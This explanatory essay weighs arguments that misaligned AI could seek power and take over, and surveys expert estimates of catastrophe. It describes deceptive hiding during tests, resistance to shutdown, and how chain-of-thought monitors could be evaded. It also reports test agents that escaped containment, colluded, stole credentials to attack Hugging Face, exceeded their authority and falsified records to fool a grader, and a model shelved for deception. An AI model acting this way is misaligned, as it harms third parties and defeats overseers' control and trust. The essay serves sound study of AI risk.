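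The treacherous turn also limits safety testing, because a test is less informative the better a misaligned system can hide. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes their test. If a misaligned system would always pass too, the probability stays at 10% after a pass. If it would fail half the time, one pass cuts the probability to about 5%, and five independent passes cut it to about 0.3%.

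A misaligned AI could hide well only if it knew when people were testing it, kept its plans out of any reasoning they could read, and cared enough about the distant future to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's inner workings, use other AI to look for lies, and protect the systems that a deceptive AI would need to attack. They admit that the benefit of examining a model's inner workings depends on how well people learn to interpret what they find.

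### Whether there is a sharp break

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly explain why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to be a point of no return. He suggests they may be thinking of something like the jump from chimpanzees to humans, but nobody has shown that AI will make such a jump. Without one, developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next, and the last safe system would closely resemble the first dangerous one.

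In a gradual transition, some misaligned systems would probably also act too soon. An AI that expected its makers to replace it with a model that had different goals might gain little by cooperating, so it might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success. Most such attempts would fail publicly. Other systems would misjudge their chances, or get caught stealing or lying on a small scale. People would then see increasingly large failures well before one that could end humanity.

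Proponents can accept that AI progress is gradual and still say that some system will be the first that could take over. Earlier systems may be very similar to it in design, but they never had the same opportunity. A system good at planning would also see that petty theft would get it caught. If developers punish each lie they detect, the model might learn to lie less or to hide its lies better, and the two outcomes could look alike in the next round of tests.

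Early takeover attempts could serve as warnings, but they could also succeed. If ten systems each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65%. So the warnings would help only if people responded to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity is bad at responding to shocks, a claim that Kraus says would take a book of its own to assess. Developers could learn a lot from a failed attempt if the next big advance were two years away, but very little if AI were improving itself from week to week.

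Kraus's objection refutes the strongest form of the claim, that evidence from weaker systems is worthless. How far that evidence can be trusted still depends on whether misaligned systems are patient and good at hiding.

### From self-preservation to catastrophe

The simplest way to correct a misaligned AI is to switch it off. Proponents of the argument reply that it would resist, since it can't pursue its goals once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this supports a case for existential risk only if the AI would resist even when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe and people had asked it to stop.

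Thorstad finds two gaps in the argument. First, an AI may have many goals, and survival can help with one while harming another, such as respecting what people want. Second, an existential catastrophe would prevent a great many goals from being achieved, so an AI's ordinary reason to survive may disappear when survival would involve such a catastrophe. To close these gaps, proponents need the same strong assumption about the AI's indifference to people that he questions when discussing power-seeking.

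He makes the same complaint about two mathematical arguments. In one, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an agent can leave its off switch alone or make it less likely that someone will press it. Let U be the value the agent expects if it stays on and P the value if it is switched off. If tampering lowers the chance of a press from g to f, an agent that maximises expected value gains

(g − f) × (U − P)

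by tampering. This is positive whenever U is greater than P, so an agent that expects to do even slightly better by staying on will interfere with the switch, provided it has no objection to interfering as such. Thornley proves a similar result from weaker assumptions.

Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when he asks. A request to stop changes the situation because it serves as a warning. Suppose that carrying on is worth 1 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. If the AI puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand, carrying on is worth about 0.9. If an urgent request from its operators raises that estimate to one in a hundred, carrying on is worth about −9, and the AI should shut down. An AI that also cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

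This works only if the AI cares about avoiding the catastrophe. If it gives no weight to what happens to people, it learns from the request only that someone is about to press the switch. Thorstad acknowledges this but argues that Thornley's theorem does not show that an AI would be so indifferent. He compares the case to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him.

The other argument, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations that never came up in training. They assume that an AI is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have made it perform perfectly in training. Suppose one such set makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state the AI could remain in for ever produces a second set, which makes the AI avoid shutdown. Both sets fit perfect performance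 in training, so the AI is equally likely to have learned either. If there are many such states, most of the possible sets make the AI avoid shutdown.

Thorstad thinks the assumption is plainly false of today's models. If it were true, an AI that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at best an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone, because it had never seen one. Models instead learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases. The CoinRun agents fit neither picture very well, because they reliably applied what they had learned to new levels but had learned the wrong lesson.

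Developers might also be able to remove the motive through training. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Thorstad objects that this training can make agents pass up rewards. In a small game where pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, such an agent chooses between the two lengths at random, even if the longer run would let it collect far more coins. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely dangerous resistance is, which he thinks nobody has established.

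### If the AI is already strong enough

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a more worried conclusion in *Misalignment or misuse?*, partly because they start from stronger assumptions. They consider AI superior to people in virtually every mental ability, and they assume that it would be able to dominate humanity. Given this, a takeover would have little downside for the AI and would permanently remove the risk of human interference. They therefore defend the claim that such an AI would try to take over, but give no independent support for the claim that it would succeed.

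They also argue that misaligned AI would be dangerous even if the theory of instrumental convergence were wrong, because people need very specific conditions to flourish and most changes a powerful system might make to the world would be bad for them. They compare this to learning that superintelligent aliens able to enslave or destroy humanity are on their way. Nobody would be reassured to hear that every theory about what the aliens want is flawed. The comparison is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is, and people have at least trained and tested the AI, which they could not do with the aliens.

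They think solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger, because whoever controlled an AI this powerful could use it to subjugate everyone else. They concede that misaligned systems with limited goals, or with habits instead of a single goal, might pose less risk of takeover than others, but nobody has yet confirmed this by experiment in complex environments.

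## What misbehaviour by current AI systems shows

The behaviour of current AI systems bears on the second and third premises, because it shows what sort of goals training tends to produce and what systems do when those goals conflict with their instructions. It can't settle whether a far more capable system would try to take over the world, because no system has yet had a realistic chance of doing so. The best-documented case of misbehaviour happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results.

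### What would count as evidence

When a system does something its makers dislike, it may only have misunderstood them. The behaviour is better evidence for the second premise if the system's reasoning identifies the action as unwanted and the system goes ahead anyway. It also matters whether the system was trained in the ordinary way or researchers deliberately built it to behave badly. The premise would look weaker if misbehaviour became steadily rarer as models improved, including in situations that developers had not trained them for.

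Researchers can test the third premise by looking for systems that, without being told to, gather access, resources or freedom from oversight because these help with some unrelated task. If capable systems with the same opportunities usually took only what the task needed, or stopped and asked, that would count against the premise.

How far an incident should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Let H be the claim that ordinary training tends to produce AI that would sacrifice human control of the future to get what it wants, and let E be the incident:

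odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

Someone who gives a hypothesis a 10% chance, and thinks an incident is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, should raise their estimate to about 18%. If AI would cheat on tests equally often whether or not the hypothesis is true, seeing it cheat should leave the estimate at 10%.

### The Hugging Face incident

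OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products to measure what the models could do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of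 a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters by the time the company began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

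### What the agents were trying to do

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

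Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. METR used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack around its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in learning about the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI says this work did not improve their scores.

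The agents are unlikely to have misunderstood their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" and went ahead anyway, and METR found no agent that took the attack to be part of its task. This evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts, and that text may not fully explain the model's behaviour.

OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of exercises that taught agents to work together. If so, training went wrong in both of the ways that proponents describe, by rewarding something its designers did not want and by teaching a lesson that the agents applied too widely.

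That supports the second premise in its modest form, that training can easily produce unintended goals. It supports the stronger form much less, since most of the agents were trying to pass a test. METR did not examine whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances. A far more capable system with the same fixation could do much more damage in trying to pass, but the incident gives little reason to think it would care who controlled the world once the test was over.

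### Seeking access and hiding it

Nobody told the agents to collect credentials or get onto the internet, but 66 of the 100 that METR looked at showed a broad interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to the group.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). A reader commented that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the system may have just been trying very hard to complete its task, and sending messages and hiding information were useful ways to do that. The reader may well be right, but this explanation supports the third premise, since it matches what Omohundro predicted about his chess robot.

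In Thorstad's terms, the agents' misbehaviour is evidence that AI systems will seek some power when it is useful, but not that they would seek enough to disempower humanity. Not all of the agents protected themselves as the chess robot would. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Bostrom's theory allows for this in software that can copy itself.

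The evidence about deception is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic grader. METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, which is some evidence that they were not biding their time as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

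These negative findings are less certain than the positive ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

### How the attack spread among agents

At first, about a fifth of the agents on the message board took part in the attack. After one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose above 90%. Some agents may have been copying their peers, while others may have joined because the attack now looked worthwhile, and we can't tell these motives apart from the figures. OpenAI gives one clear example of influence, in which an agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but then treated another agent's post saying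 "GO", with a six-minute deadline, as permission.

Kraus had suggested that billions of other AI agents would oppose a misaligned superintelligence. The incident makes this seem less likely, at least when the agents are mostly copies of one model, as they were here.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it because it might manipulate a real person. METR notes, however, that such agents were working from a hacked system at the time. These scruples are hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces minds with no human values. But they rarely stopped the agents, and a more capable system with equally weak scruples would be dangerous.

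### Security failure or early warning

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, starts from another incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed Medicare's public inbox. Korman thinks the real danger from AI is mundane, and that people who fear extinction are making it worse. In his account, they imagine a superintelligence that can get past any security control, so they see little use in controls and put all their hope in alignment.

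This is a plausible diagnosis of what went wrong at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed the messaging and internet access in late May. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it was not monitoring these tests.

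Although poor security explains how the agents got out, it does not explain why they tried. Ordinary software does not look for a way off the machine when it gets stuck. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in an environment OpenAI had tested, which suggests that containment will get harder as models improve. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint to Korman's, that OpenAI's own account wrongly treats the problem as mostly "prosaic".

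Cotra reads the incident as a major warning. She writes that it feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. She adds that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been.

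The incident is strong evidence for one part of this scenario, that agents can organise themselves on a large scale. Agents near the end of their runs handed unfinished projects to newer ones, so a shared purpose can outlast any one agent. But that purpose was to beat a grader. Cotra's later steps require agents that aim to stay in control of a company for months or years, which nobody observed in July.

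### Whether the test caused the behaviour

ExploitGym asked models to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks and, in OpenAI's version, let some run for days. The misbehaviour was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that these conditions had a large effect. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way for an ordinary user. However, the behaviour may also occur outside tests, because people also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

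A sceptic might add that the agents were role-playing. Models learn from a lot of science fiction, and some of the agents' excited talk about a "swarm" and a "collective" may be imitation. But the agents also wrote that Hugging Face was a real third party, and the stolen credentials worked regardless of why the agents used them. Role-playing would matter more for predicting what other systems will do, because a model may play a role in one setting but not in another.

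Similar reports have come from other companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta have seen models escape their test environments. It also says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents show that the problem is not limited to one company's training, but the counts don't measure how often it occurs.

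### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

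Barnett and colleagues had argued that AI becomes safer as companies find faults and fix them. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse aligned than the model before it, but the correction process worked, since OpenAI found the fault and gave up a planned release because of it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests openly, so the case provides little evidence about a system that could recognise the tests and behave well in them.

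### Whether developers can reduce misbehaviour

After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This fits the view that the test conditions brought out much of the behaviour.

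Even so, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. If 5% of 20,000 agents would break into other systems without these protections, the reduction would cut that number from 1,000 to ten. In July, a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 agents came to use. The result also shows only that a model behaves better under certain instructions, not that training has removed its tendency to misbehave.

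OpenAI now also rewards models in training for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is building exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. In August the company said it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. This response is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people respond badly to warnings, though the warning was unusually public and the pause covered one company.

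OpenAI's other main defence is to have AI monitors read each agent's chain of thought. In later checks, the monitors were very good at flagging what the July agents had done, but their task was easier because the agents had written their plans down. METR found that agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the grader would not read it. A more capable system that expected people to read its reasoning might not write its plans down so clearly.

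## How likely researchers think catastrophe is

Some researchers estimate the probability of catastrophe by splitting the argument into steps and estimating the probability of each. Others ask many informed people for an overall guess. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face can raise or lower an estimate but do not provide a starting one. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimated probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites values from effectively zero, for LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

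### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and then multiplied the probabilities together. The right-hand column below shows the running product after each premise.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
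| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| A version that is safe in use is much harder to build than a dangerous one that still looks attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

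Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected that a system that would never seek power in any situation would be very difficult to build. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to produce one. He also expected tests to reveal many problems before release, unless the system was actively deceiving its makers.

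Carlsmith thought that if the third premise is true, some developers would probably release dangerous systems anyway, and competition would push others to follow. He gave the fifth premise a probability of only 40% because he saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human control.

The drops in the right-hand column show where Carlsmith expected humanity to avoid catastrophe. He gave nearly four fifths of the probability to futures in which such AI doesn't arrive by 2070, nobody has a strong incentive to build it, or making it safe is not much harder than making it dangerous. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises but keeps his other four numbers would put the risk at about 10%.

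Carlsmith's increase to above 10% in May 2022 need not reflect a dramatic change of mind. If the first five probabilities rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product is slightly over 10%.

This sensitivity is also a weakness, because the inputs are guesses. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also had more general doubts, because specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and because the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

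Carlsmith published the numbers anyway because he thought they communicated his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. A reader who rejects the 5% estimate can say which of the six premises they dispute.

### Whether multiplying many steps gives too low an answer

Yudkowsky warns against what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone makes a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. One reason is that people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. If someone never gives any step more than 80%, the conclusion's probability cannot exceed 26% with six steps or 11% with ten, whatever the evidence.

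People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's fifth probability applies to a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, people have probably ignored several warnings and failed to cooperate. Someone who bases their estimate of the chance of recovery on today's institutions will be too optimistic.

Carlsmith's conclusion could also be true even if one of his premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the scenarios this leaves out.

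But estimating the conclusion's probability directly has the opposite fault, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. Reaching 90% through Carlsmith's six premises requires an average probability of about 98% for each.

Carlsmith tried to check for these biases by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he had grown used to the original numbers and tried to keep the two versions consistent. A better check would be to have people who had never seen his figures estimate the long and short versions separately.

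### Whether P(doom) means anything

Pinker ridicules such numbers in his November 2026 essay. Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that this is higher than the probability a betting market gives Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination.

The comparison is a joke, but it brings out a real difference between the two numbers. Traders who misjudge Rubio's chances lose money, they can study many earlier nominations, and they will learn the answer in 2028. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Even waiting would not settle much. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and another gives 20%. If humanity comes through safely, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only

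0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

and if it doesn't, there may be nobody left to keep score.

Katja Grace, who leads surveys of AI researchers at the research group AI Impacts, answers a similar criticism in the group's *FAQ*. She agrees that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts, but says people have no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already acting on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. Carlsmith makes much the same point.

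This is a good reply to anyone who treats refusing to give a number as neutral. It doesn't show that any particular number is well founded, but a decision often doesn't need a precise one. If a safeguard is worth having even when the risk of catastrophe is only 1%, its supporters don't have to settle whether the true figure is 1% or 40%.

A more practical problem is that people use the same term for answers to different questions. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, several researchers gave their own figures. Klainerman (2026) collects these in a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly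 said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

If the risk were the same every year, 10% in a decade would be about 1% a year, and 70% in three years would be about 33% a year. The gap between Hubinger's and Williams's estimates is therefore much larger than a comparison of 10% with 70% implies, although Williams's condition accounts for some of it. Hubinger was also talking about future systems. Common Dreams quotes him saying "the risk from present models is low".

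Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, once put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at "50/50". He was not estimating when, or whether, AI will reach that level. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This statement is more urgent than his earlier one, but it doesn't include a number, so the size of the change is unclear, and an average of all these estimates would mean very little.

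### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking many people the same question. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% replied, a total of 2,778 people, making this the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

The group asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median near 50% for a similar question, but its respondents were a self-selected audience at Harvard.

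AI Impacts randomly gave each of the other respondents one of two variants of the question. The median was again 5% for catastrophe within the next hundred years, but 10% for catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a mechanism may have made the danger easier to imagine.

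Nearly all respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and the median was again 5%. The result therefore changes fairly little with the wording of the question, though the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. The apparent doubling in a year may reflect the question's wording, since the 2023 median was already 10% when the question mentioned loss of control. Only a comparison of identical questions could show that researchers had become more worried. Alexander's guess that the numbers would be higher today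 is plausible, because the answers predate most of the progress and all of the incidents of 2026.

### Who answers, and what the questions suggest

The most common objection to the 2023 survey is that researchers who were worried about AI were more likely to take part. The response rate was 15%, so this could in principle change the results greatly. If every researcher who did not reply thought the risk was below 5%, only about 8% of all the researchers contacted would put it at 5% or more. The survey's large sample would not correct for this bias.

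AI Impacts therefore has to show that the people who didn't respond were not very different from those who did. It described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents, usually $50, so that people with little interest in the subject would also reply. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped questions was among the least worried, the median answers would still be 5%.

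The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their answers are the strongest evidence because people who had at most discussed the subject a few times are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so the share of AI safety specialists was probably no higher than that.

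The survey had smaller biases in both directions. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also replied less often, but their median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment were higher. This evidence makes it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the 5% figure, though it doesn't prove that the majority who didn't reply agreed with those who did.

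Other critics object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, says he read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

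AI Impacts answers that it asks about the same topic in several ways to find out whether the wording matters. It also asked half of the respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before it mentioned extinction. These variations address the charge that one loaded sentence produced the result, but they can't rule out that asking about extinction at all makes it seem more likely, since every version did that.

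Researchers at University College London avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threats were not their main concern. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those invited responded to the survey. The two results are compatible in any case, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

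Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people who get a lot of email were less likely to reply. Others were suspicious because some of AI Impacts' funding comes from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace says such funding has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. She also says she wrote one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

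Some people may also write 5% when they only mean "very unlikely". They may not have thought about whether they would bet at odds of one in twenty or one in ten thousand. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates. The surveys are much better evidence that concern is common among AI researchers than that the risk is 5%.

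### AI safety leaders and superforecasters

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates in surveys. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

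These respondents have thought about the subject for longer than most AI researchers, but many of them chose their careers because they already considered the risk high. The organisers also chose whom to invite. The question did not mention AI, so the figures include nuclear war and any other way humanity might lose control of its future. Some respondents did not count disempowerment if human values still guided events. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

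Two surveys from 2021 show how much such results depend on who answers and how. A MIRI employee asked researchers at several organisations to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by not doing what the people deploying it intended. The median of 44 answers was 30%. Another team surveyed 75 people in the same field and got a median of 10%, even though its question also covered misuse.

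That team offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. MIRI's own staff also made up a larger share of respondents in the first survey, and their average answer was 80%, compared with about 21% for respondents from OpenAI. The leaders' medians therefore partly reflect where the respondents worked.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed long-term risks and then gave probabilities. The median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Individual estimates varied far more than these medians. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

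Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody knows how well this skill carries over to events several decades away, but most AI experts have no forecasting record. Specialists may also overrate the importance of their own subject.

However, superforecasters in the same tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts gave 8.6%, which was better but still far too low. People who expect slow progress have less reason to fear a takeover this century, so this error counts somewhat against the low estimates of extinction risk. But it was only one question, and being right about the speed of progress does not make anyone right about what goals AI will have.

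A better test would compare people's forecasts on many shorter-term questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. Over time, the results should show whether the people who worry most about AI also predict its progress best.

### Why experts disagree

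Severin Field studied why experts' estimates differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers.

Field found that the answers clustered around two views. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Other experts saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. These views roughly correspond to rejecting or accepting the third and fourth premises of the argument from power-seeking. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what kind of thing advanced AI will be.

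Many of the experts did not know the basic concepts. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The alignment problem was more familiar, with 33% knowing at most the name and 47% knowing it well or fairly well. Unfamiliarity with a term is not always serious, though, since 41% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a specialised tool in machine learning. And 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so some of those unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence" must have accepted the idea behind it.

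Experts who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data give this only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate the risks was −0.23. Squaring it gives

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

so differences in familiarity go with only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about why it might be dangerous. When Field gave the participants short readings about AI, their answers did not change significantly. And philosophers such as Thorstad and Gallow know instrumental convergence very well and still doubt that it leads to catastrophe.

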